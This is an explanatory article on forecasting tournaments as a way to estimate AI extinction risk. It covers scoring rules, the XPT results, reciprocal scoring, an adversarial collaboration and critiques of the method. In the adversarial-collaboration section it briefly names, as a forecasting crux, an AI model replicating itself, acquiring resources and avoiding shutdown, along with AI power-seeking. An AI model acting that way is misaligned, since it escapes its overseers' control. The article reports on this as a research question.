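# Forecasting tournaments as a way to assess AI risk: the critiques, the alternatives and the track records

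## What a forecasting tournament is and how it came to be applied to AI risk

A forecasting tournament is a contest in which people give probabilities for precisely worded questions about the future, and organisers score them on accuracy once the outcomes are known. Researchers developed the format mostly on questions about elections, conflicts and prices. Since 2022 they have also used it to ask how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a global catastrophe, and the answers are disputed.

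The dispute began with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. The psychologist Philip Tetlock runs the Institute with Ezra Karger and Josh Rosenberg. The XPT brought together domain experts and superforecasters, people who had been highly accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on short-term geopolitical and economic questions. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. Participants had four months to discuss their reasons and could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's forecasts much.

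### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a ceasefire will last until the end of the year. The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecaster scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the ceasefire lasts and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it breaks. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25 on each.

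The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For the same forecast, it is ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the ceasefire lasts and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it breaks. A score closer to zero is better.

Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. If a forecaster thinks an event has probability q but reports p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the score is lowest when p equals q. Exaggerating to look bold worsens the expected score, and so does hedging towards 50%.

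The Brier and logarithmic rules differ in how they penalize confident mistakes. A Brier score cannot be worse than 1, while a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity. This difference seldom matters much on everyday questions, but it matters a good deal for very small probabilities, such as the two XPT medians.

| Probability given | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not happen | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, event does not happen |
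|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 3% | 0.94 | 0.0009 | −3.51 | −0.030 |
| 0.38% | 0.99 | 0.00001 | −5.57 | −0.004 |

If an event occurs, a forecaster who gave it a 0.38% chance gets a Brier score only 0.05 worse than one who gave it 3%, the same difference as between forecasts of 70% and 80%. Under the logarithmic rule, the difference in score between 0.38% and 3% is about fifteen times that between 70% and 80%. If the event does not occur, forecasts of 0.38% and 3% score almost the same on a single question under either rule.

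A single score is weak evidence of skill, since good forecasters can be unlucky. Scores over many questions can be used alongside a check of calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster says 80%, the event occurs about 80% of the time. Accuracy also depends on how sharply a forecaster can tell the two outcomes apart. AI Impacts, a research group that reviewed the evidence from tournaments, compared two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one who is 80% confident and right 80% of the time and another who is 93% confident and right 93% of the time. Their average Brier scores are 0.16 and about 0.07, where lower is better. (AI Impacts gives figures twice as large because Brier's original formula adds the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no".)

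Tetlock advises forecasters to start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past, and then adjust for the details of the case. One tournament question asked whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. If six of the previous twenty years had seen a fatal incident, a forecaster could start at 30%. Those twenty years are the reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate the base rate, and choosing it takes judgment. A forecaster who thought that tensions had changed the situation five years earlier would count only the last five years and could get a very different number.

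AI Impacts found good support for using base rates. When volunteers in Tetlock's tournament explained their forecasts, the use of comparison classes was the only principle from their training that was associated with significantly better accuracy. But AI-caused extinction has no past cases to count. A forecaster could compare it to new technologies in general, failed predictions of doom, or species that met a more capable competitor, and each would give a very different starting point. AI Impacts acknowledged that base rates might be of little use for some questions about advanced AI, but still recommended that people use them more than they naturally would.

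### The IARPA tournament and the first superforecasters

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group gave probabilities on hundreds of questions, mostly about geopolitics. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers online. The project combined the volunteers' forecasts and moved the result closer to 0% or 100%. By its own account, its Brier scores were 60% better than the control group's in the first year and 78% better in the second.

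Each year the project named the most accurate 2% of its volunteers superforecasters and put them on teams together the following year. About 70% kept that status from one year to the next, whereas nearly all would have lost it if they had only been lucky. Across all volunteers, accuracy in one year had a correlation of 0.65 with accuracy in the next. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were also more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. Some of the skill could be taught. The project assigned a one-hour training module at random, and the volunteers who took it did better in all four years.

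So forecasting skill exists and lasts, at least on the kind of question that IARPA asked. IARPA chose questions for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%, and they generally concerned events more than a month but less than a year away. These limits suit a tournament because questions that resolve quickly let organisers score people while the contest is still running. Also, a question that everyone rightly puts near 0% does little to separate good forecasters from mediocre ones.

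AI-caused extinction by 2100 falls outside IARPA's target range for both probability and time horizon. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.38%, about a twenty-sixth of the lowest probability IARPA was aiming for, and in 2022 the deadline was 78 years away.

### From geopolitics to extinction

In the summer of 2021, Tetlock and Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, applied for a grant to run a tournament on existential risk. Karger explained the reasons to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which had a table of his personal estimates of the risks to humanity, including a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2120. Many people cited the table, though it held one person's opinions on several fields. Then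 COVID-19 spread, and some people claimed to have predicted it. Karger and Tetlock looked for a systematic survey of what experts thought about such risks, but found only individual estimates in books and blogs and a hurried poll at a conference. The definitions of AI risk they found ranged from people being annoyed by AI to human extinction.

Karger acknowledged that most evidence on how to get good forecasts from people comes from questions where the true answer is between 20% and 80%.

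In March 2022, shortly before the XPT, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that existing tournaments were a poor fit for the subject, because the most important questions may take decades to resolve and those that resolve quickly may have little bearing on them. They proposed asking both kinds. Short-run questions would serve as early-warning indicators, and organisers could score them in the normal way. On long-run questions, forecasters would be rewarded for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. They also wanted participants to practise on probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds, since even seasoned professionals would come to the task unprepared.

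### The design of the XPT

Tetlock's team recruited participants through a notice headed *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, which used the project's earlier name. The topics were AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war, over periods of less than three years, ten years, and thirty years or more. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar's summary of the AI results, written with the Institute, swaps these two numbers, though its own table lists 88 superforecasters.

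Among the experts, 32 specialised in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk and 9 in climate. Two analysts selected them on publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. They were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction from AI is common, against 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* put the tournament's drop-out rates at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who took part were unusually open to unorthodox beliefs. If so, the experts' median forecast of the risk is higher than the wider profession's would be, though nobody tested this in the tournament.

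The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up either of superforecasters or of experts from all the fields, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and everyone could revise again. Finally, each team looked at other teams' conclusions and made its last changes. Participants wrote out their reasons at every stage, more than five million words in all, and the best explanations could win prizes.

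Everyone answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction. Each person also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, on matters such as the cost of the largest AI training run, and could answer more. The full set came to 172 questions, 38 of which had known outcomes by the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

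Karger said that the team spent about six months on definitions. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained. Ord's "existential catastrophe" is broader, since it covers any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, even if billions of people survive. Ord's 10% and the XPT's figures are therefore estimates for different outcomes.

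### What the participants estimated

Hadshar gives these medians for the two AI questions. The domain experts here are the AI specialists only.

| Risk from AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | Domain experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
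| Extinction | Domain experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

People also quote larger figures for extinction caused by AI. In the 2024 interview, Karger recalled 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, but those are the medians for extinction from all causes. The medians for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 were 20% for experts and 9% for superforecasters.

The experts' median forecast for extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters' median of one in a million. For extinction by 2100, it was about eight times the superforecasters' median. For 2100, the experts' median for extinction was a quarter of their median for a catastrophe in which AI kills a tenth of humanity, and the superforecasters' was a little under a fifth of theirs. Dividing one median by another is crude, but it suggests that the groups disagreed mainly about how likely such a catastrophe was by that date, and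 less about how likely it was to end in extinction.

The superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, nearly twice their figure for AI. But they thought AI was more likely to cause extinction, at 0.38% compared with 0.074% for nuclear weapons. Of all the risks in the tournament, superforecasters and experts disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, measured in percentage points.

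Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive does not seem to account for the whole difference between the superforecasters' and the AI experts' forecasts of extinction. In a survey after the tournament, participants were asked to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully substitute for human labour, or had transformed the world as profoundly as that would. On this assumption, the superforecasters who replied raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, which left a sixfold gap. On a different assumption, that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, the medians were 1% and 3%. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because only 23 experts answered these questions and the survey did not define extinction as the tournament had.

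Superforecasters still took the problem seriously despite their lower estimates. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among the various risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The one exception was a question about dividing $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks, where the superforecasters, in their final answers, put nuclear risk ahead of AI.

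In *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander pointed out that superforecasters and experts got similar results except on events that had never happened before, such as global nuclear war, engineered pandemics and disaster from AI. Forecasters have no base rates for such events, and the track record that earned superforecasters their name doesn't cover them.

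People have drawn different lessons from this. Those who run the tournaments want to test and improve the forecasts. They argue that anyone who makes AI policy already relies on some estimate of the risk, usually an unstated one. Others think that no meaningful probability is available for such an event and that governments should act without one, by taking precautions or making society more resilient. A third group prefers to rely on detailed arguments about AI itself. They think that someone who understands how advanced systems are likely to behave has better grounds for a view than a generalist with a good record of forecasting elections and ceasefires.

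## The case for using tournaments on AI risk

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who run tournaments on existential risk, acknowledged in their 2022 proposal that ordinary forecasting tournaments are "misaligned" with the goal of producing forecasts of existential risk that governments can act on. They noted that the answers take a long time to arrive, that a bare probability persuades few people, and that it doesn't show a policymaker what to do next.

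Karger and his colleagues still wanted to run a tournament on AI risk, to bring policymakers' unstated estimates into the open. He told Rodriguez and Harris that people at congressional hearings and workshops on AI assume the risk is large enough to matter but rarely give the probability they start from. If researchers publish what experts and accurate forecasters believe, others can at least say where they disagree. Karger compared this to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected expectations of inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s. The comparison is limited, because economists soon find out whether those forecasts were right.

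The proposal does not depend on accurate forecasts decades ahead. It predicts that accuracy will fall quickly with distance, and cites economic modelling in which policymakers could make do with short-run forecasts at acceptable cost, as long as they could revise their decisions as new information arrived. On this view, a tournament is useful if it helps governments through the next five to ten years, then the five to ten after that.

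As a rough model, they supposed that a forecast looking t years ahead keeps a share of short-term accuracy equal to d raised to the power √t. They set d at 0.75 for ordinary scoring and 0.9 for reciprocal scoring, which gives forecasters feedback within days. At fifty years, forecasts would keep 13% of short-term accuracy under ordinary scoring and 47% under reciprocal scoring. They then multiplied accuracy by a second curve representing how much time a warning leaves to act. Usefulness peaked at 5 to 10 years ahead under ordinary scoring and at 20 to 40 years under reciprocal scoring. They acknowledged that both values of d are guesses, so the longer horizon for reciprocal scoring is a hypothesis that the tournaments would have to test.

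### Remedies for forecasts, questions, explanations and policies

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock wanted to improve forecasts by having experts nominate early signs of each distant outcome, choosing events that correlate strongly with that outcome and weakly with each other. They also recommended the logarithmic score because it severely penalizes confident mistakes.

Some scholars would go further and penalize underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates, since underestimates are more dangerous. The paper rejects this and argues that forecasters should report what they believe, and policymakers should then decide how much caution a given probability calls for. If policymakers ignore anything below 1%, researchers should explain to them why small probabilities matter, not change the forecasts.

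Choosing good questions is harder, because there is no agreed measure of a good question. The authors proposed conditional trees, which lead from a near event to a distant one by way of conditional forecasts. A branch is useful if people's forecasts of the distant event differ greatly depending on how the near event turns out, and if people agree with each other within each branch. The "evidence ratio" for a near event A and a later event X captures both:

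Evidence ratio = |mean p(X given A) − mean p(X given not-A)| ÷ (average standard deviation within the two branches + a small constant)

In the paper's invented example, the near event is an AI system scoring above 70% by 2030 on APPS, a set of programming problems. If that happens, forecasters give a 45% chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in a year by 2045. If it doesn't, they give 10%. Suppose individual answers have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in each branch. The ratio of the gap between the branches to the standard deviation is then about 35 ÷ 10 = 3.5. If the tree instead starts with whether the Boston Red Sox win the 2030 World Series, both branches have 15% and the ratio is zero.

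The ratio shows which questions forecasters expect to be informative. A group that shares a mistaken theory of AI could still produce a tree with a very high ratio.

The paper proposed rewarding explanations that make other people's forecasts more accurate. Suppose a reader gives an event a 30% chance, reads an argument for it and moves to 50%. If the event happens, the reader's Brier score improves from 0.49 to 0.25, and the argument's writer earns 0.24 points. If it does not happen, the score worsens from 0.09 to 0.25, and the writer loses 0.16 points. Writers therefore lose points for arguments that are persuasive but misleading. The XPT tried to put this idea into practice, but few participants changed their minds about AI, and nobody can yet score an argument about 2100 in this way.

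Ordinary conditional forecasts can also mislead about the effects of policies. Suppose forecasters estimate deaths from a pandemic with and without a government mask mandate. They may predict more deaths with the mandate even if they think masks save lives, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) addressed this by asking forecasters to suppose that the government imposes the policy immediately and everything else stays the same. They could then estimate the policy's effect by comparing this forecast with a baseline forecast. For existential risks, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock would subtract the probability of catastrophe with the policy from the probability without it, and divide the result by the policy's cost.

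They illustrated the possible gain with a biological threat that has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity by 2100. In their example, a policymaker who asks one trusted expert for advice reduces the risk to 8%, while one who uses all four remedies reduces it to 5.7%. They called these effect sizes guesswork and acknowledged that the policy estimates have the weakest support, because nobody can observe what would have happened if a government had acted at once. Two teams that agree about a policy may also share a misconception.

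### How reciprocal scoring works

Most of these remedies rely on reciprocal scoring, since they need a way to reward people for answers that nobody can check. The procedure has four steps.

1. Organisers recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them at random into two teams that cannot communicate.
2. The members of each team research the question, discuss it among themselves and enter their forecasts.
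3. The organisers calculate the median forecast of each team.
4. They pay each forecaster according to the squared distance between that person's forecast and the other team's median. The smaller the distance, the larger the prize.

When forecasters are scored on how well their answers match, they learn their scores as soon as the forecasts are in, even if the question is about 2100, but this rule alone does not favour careful work. Karger, Monrad and colleagues considered three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. If everyone answers 0, nobody gains by switching, and the same is true of the other two numbers.

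The method therefore also assumes that Bob and Charlie know at least one participant always does the serious work, and that they expect anyone who does it to reach the same answer. Their best strategy is then to do the work too. This is why the method needs forecasters with good records and reputations to protect.

In a second model, forecasters also care about the truth. Let θ be the true value, f a forecaster's forecast and m the average forecast of the others. The forecaster loses α(f − θ)² for being far from the truth and π(f − m)² for being far from the others, where α is how much the truth matters to them and π is the size of the prize. Their best forecast is an average of what they think is true and what they think the others will say, weighted by α/(α + π) and π/(α + π). If they expect the others to be unbiased, the two estimates are equal and they report honestly.

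If forecasters expect the others to be wrong by b, then under the same formula they move their own forecasts b × π/(α + π) towards the others' answer. When they care equally about the prize and the truth, they move halfway towards an answer they believe is wrong. A bigger prize gets more effort out of people, but it also gives them more to lose by disagreeing with the crowd.

Private knowledge causes a similar problem. A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language has a reason to ignore it if nobody on the other team will have seen it. The proposed solution is to use large teams that share information freely. If each of fifty people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

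### The evidence for it

Karger, Monrad and colleagues first tested the method on questions whose answers would soon be known. In early June 2021, they asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly assigned these people to three groups. Two groups competed for $100 prizes, one under Brier scoring and the other under reciprocal scoring, which rewarded forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters. The researchers told the third, a control group, that a lottery would decide its prizes. Seventeen superforecasters also took part under Brier scoring. The figures below are median errors on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

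| Group | Participants | Error of the central forecast | Error over the full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as Brier scoring on the central forecast and slightly worse on the full range, where people also gave high and low estimates. Both groups beat the control group. This is good evidence that the incentive works over three and a half weeks on subjects with plenty of public data, but it doesn't show whether the incentive works when neither team has data.

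The second study was closer to the intended use. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of Covid-19, and how much each of 13 policies or bundles of policies would reduce deaths if the government imposed it immediately. The teams had no contact but ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. They expected a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, more than 40,000 that year.

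Later research on the pandemic supported parts of the ranking. The forecasters ranked a ban on gatherings of more than fifty people second from last, and a study of 114 European areas also found that limits on large gatherings did relatively little. But the forecasters thought the stay-at-home order was the most effective single policy, whereas several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders compared with other measures. The authors replied that the order in their question was stricter than most of those American states adopted.

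The baseline forecasts are easier to check, and they were too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 the forecasters expected about 110,000 deaths, but the United States had recorded nearly 317,000 by the end of September. The two teams agreed closely about policies while underestimating deaths, so their agreement is evidence that the method gives stable answers but not necessarily accurate ones.

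### Guessing the consensus

Critics of reciprocal scoring worry that forecasters paid to match a consensus will try to guess it. The defence, as Scott Alexander described it in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, is that if all the teams expect each other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on. In an anonymous survey after the Covid-19 tournament, 12 of the 19 forecasters who completed it said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and seven said they sometimes had not. Those seven put the average difference between their reports and their beliefs at about 15%, which is small next to the eightfold gap between superforecasters and AI experts on extinction.

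AI risk is a harder test of reciprocal scoring, partly because earlier forecasts are public. A superforecaster who must predict what other superforecasters will say about extinction by 2100 can look up the XPT's median of 0.38% and stay close to it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock wrote that reciprocal scoring works only if neither team can know the other's starting beliefs, and that it fails if people can take lazy shortcuts. Karger also wants to publish estimates regularly so that people can follow how beliefs change, but each publication makes the shortcut easier. If the medians then stay stable, the forecasters may have good reasons for their view or may be copying the last result.

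As a safeguard, the authors proposed trusting these scores only where they reduce noise or bias in the estimates, or help to predict observable outcomes. On AI, that means checking the forecasters against questions that resolve within a few years.

### The adversarial collaboration

The Institute looked for such questions in April and May 2023, when it followed the XPT with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, whom the researchers found through the effective altruism community and the staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Because the researchers picked people from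 the two ends of the debate, neither group's median is good evidence of what forecasters or AI experts in general believe.

Participants read background material, exchanged arguments online and talked on video calls for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the arguments they had heard.

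The main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would move the two sides closer together. Most of the questions would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Concerned participants would worry less if AI progressed for years without such a finding. The skeptics would raise their estimate of the risk from about 0.1% to 1% if there were one, but they gave that only about a 1% chance, so they hardly expected to change their minds.

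Otherwise the two groups mostly wanted to know different things. The concerned group cared about progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and about whether major powers would go to war. The skeptics' leading cruxes were new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Neither group was much influenced by near-term economic effects or many measures of AI capability, which take up much of the public debate. Both groups thought it would be highly informative to learn whether their own peers had changed their minds.

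Answering one of the top questions would narrow the gap by an expected 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7, or about 5%. The effect is small partly for a mathematical reason. If two groups knew of a single question that was likely to bring them together, they would already disagree less, because each would have allowed for the probable answer. Several questions together might narrow the gap more, but the researchers did not measure how the answers were correlated.

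Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so the disagreement did not seem to come from carelessness or misunderstanding. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that there was no evidence that people would have agreed after 1,000 hours instead of 50 or 100. The two groups also agreed that AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned group.

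The two groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the skeptics 30%, to a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, a collapse in population and very low human wellbeing.

Some of the remaining difference goes beyond AI. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the fact that humans drove large mammals extinct on most continents after arriving there, and they expected humanity to be in a similar position to those mammals once AI was much more capable. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

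It is fairly normal for participants in adversarial collaborations not to change their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects said somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Tournament organizers can fairly claim to have learned where the two camps differ on AI. But they had hoped that short-term questions would settle much of the long-term dispute, and the project gives little support for that.

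### A worked example from biology

Conditional forecasts may be more useful on narrower risks. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about large language models. The participants estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

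The median expert's baseline estimate was 0.3% a year. It rose to 1.5% on the assumption that language models had reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It fell back to 0.4% with safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These three numbers are more useful to a government than a single probability of doom, because it can learn from them what warning sign to watch for, how much experts think it matters and what response might help.

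Most participants did not expect AI to outperform humans on the virology test until after 2030. According to a TIME article republished by Wish Pittsburgh, testing by the researcher Seth Donoughe showed that AI had already done so by the time the study came out in July 2025. The participants were badly wrong about timing, but their conditional estimate can still be useful. Anyone who accepted it in advance now has a reason to think the risk is higher and to want the safeguards sooner.

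We will not know soon from experience whether 1.5% is right. The chance of getting through ten years without such an epidemic is 86% if the annual risk is 1.5%, and 97% if it is 0.3%, so a decade without one would be very weak evidence for the lower figure. People who misjudged how quickly AI would pass the test may also have misjudged what passing it would allow an attacker to do.

Another approach is to build the estimate from its parts, as Luca Righetti did in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, using historical cases, expert judgment and base rates. Righetti supposed that AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. The annual probability of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, or about 12,000 additional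 expected deaths a year. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar median estimates. Righetti's figures are of the same order of magnitude as the Institute's, though the two sets are not fully independent, since Righetti advises the Institute and co-authored its study.

### Whether the forecasts have improved any decisions

Marcus Abramovitch thinks that this work has had very little practical benefit. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), Abramovitch estimated that donors in the effective altruism movement had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. Abramovitch argued that this much money should by now have produced clear cases where a forecast led to a better decision, but could find almost none. Other causes funded by the same donors have got hens out of cages and saved lives from malaria.

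Abramovitch was the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year and made tens of thousands of dollars on another, Polymarket. Abramovitch complains that enthusiasts started with a tool and went looking for problems, as people did with blockchain. Most of the money went to platforms and software, whereas someone who needed forecasts would have paid teams to make them. Forecasting is also fun, and Abramovitch suspects that this makes it easy to mistake for useful work.

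Some of the replies disputed the amounts. Abramovitch had listed the Swift Centre, a forecasting group, as receiving millions. A representative of the group said it had not, and that most of its income came from clients. Abramovitch agreed to correct this. Another commenter thought forecasting received perhaps $10 million a year that donors could otherwise spend on AI and the long-term future. The foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, granted $15.9 million through its Forecasting Fund in 2025 and has since closed the fund.

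A superforecaster at the charity Founders Pledge shared some of the skepticism and knew of no important institution that would act differently on a forecast of 65% than on one of 63%, but still valued the process. Most of the people interviewed for a recent grant to a security think tank saw good forecasts as almost a by-product of writing clear questions and bringing out disagreements.

Josh Rosenberg, the Institute's chief executive, replied to Abramovitch that the Institute had informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their models' capabilities, advised senior US national security officials and contributed to research at British and American government agencies. Most of the details are confidential. In one public example, the XPT helped inspire Open Philanthropy's call for proposals for better tests of AI capabilities, because XPT participants had predicted that models would soon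 master most existing tests. Rosenberg also pointed to citations in the *International AI Safety Report* and other reports for policymakers.

Rosenberg admitted that the work's impact was "far from the dream" and was unsure whether it would have enough impact in future. Typical experts and superforecasters had often underestimated progress in AI capabilities, and the Institute had yet to identify the people whose AI forecasts deserve trust. It hopes to find them through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and expects AI systems to make forecasts much cheaper. Rosenberg thought the Institute should be compared with think tanks and public research groups such as Our World in Data, whose effects are also diffuse and hard to measure.

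That comparison is reasonable, and most policy research would struggle to pass Abramovitch's test. But outsiders cannot give much weight to successes they can't examine, and the clearest public example is a funder of the Institute acting on the Institute's results. It also matters whether the advice was right, because a company that relied on forecasts of slow progress could have ended up with weaker safeguards than it needed. Karger had already conceded to Rodriguez and Harris that there was less evidence that this kind of judgment is useful than there was for weather or economic forecasts, and that policymakers find it hard to rely on an unexplained number from strangers. One of the researchers who answered Abramovitch was planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions, which would test the claim directly.

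## The objection that skill at forecasting extinction cannot be measured

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable for governments to use, however carefully forecasters estimate them. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they called the XPT the best-executed exercise of its kind, but concluded that its numbers mainly reflect how much different groups worry about AI. They object to the use of such forecasts in public policy, though not in academic research or by private companies, partly because they think a government owes people a justification when it restricts their freedom.

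### Where a probability could come from

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic by counting similar past cases, deducing it from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgment.

Insurers estimate a driver's accident risk from past cases. The estimate might vary by 20% depending on which set of drivers they use, which is tolerable. Political events are harder, but Tetlock has argued that even a Greek exit from the eurozone had precedents of a sort, such as failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced currency conversions. For extinction from AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass casualties as precedents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They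 accept that every event is unique to some degree and that choosing a reference class always takes intuition. But they think AI is so unusual that the past can offer only qualitative lessons, not a usable number.

Theory can make up for missing cases in physical systems. No human has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer impacts become as their energy rises. They can extend that relationship to impacts nobody has observed. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide.

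Extending a trend is much less reliable when people are involved. The blogger titotal illustrates this in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* with a published analysis of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years. The death tolls followed a power law, a pattern in which attacks become rarer at a steady rate as the toll multiplies. Extending this pattern to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next fifty years. titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously. The data cover three orders of magnitude and the extension covers another seven, so a slight downward bend in the trend could make the answer a thousand times smaller. The trend's slope also changed a good deal over the fifty years.

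Some rare events involving AI do allow this kind of extrapolation. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) predicted how often users' queries would be likely to draw specific harmful outputs from a model. It used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, including sets in which no query had passed the threshold of interest. Its forecasts of the frequency were accurate for 19 substances. The researchers had thousands of comparable trials and could check their forecasts against further queries, but nobody can run comparable trials of human extinction.

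People have tried to build theories of AI progress, for example by assuming that human-level AI will need about as much computation as the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such assumptions far weaker than those used to forecast asteroid impacts, and point out that the AI assumptions do not address loss of control.

That leaves judgment, and the judgments differ enormously. In the XPT, the middle half of the AI experts gave estimates between 0.25% and 12% for extinction from AI by 2100. Among superforecasters, the upper quartile was 1% and the lower quartile was too close to zero to see on the published graph. The experts' upper quartile was at least a hundred times the superforecasters' lower quartile, after the two groups had spent months trying to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the participants' reasons and found speculation of the sort anyone might offer,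 such as an AI that cools the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally wipes out humanity.

### Whether a good record elsewhere helps

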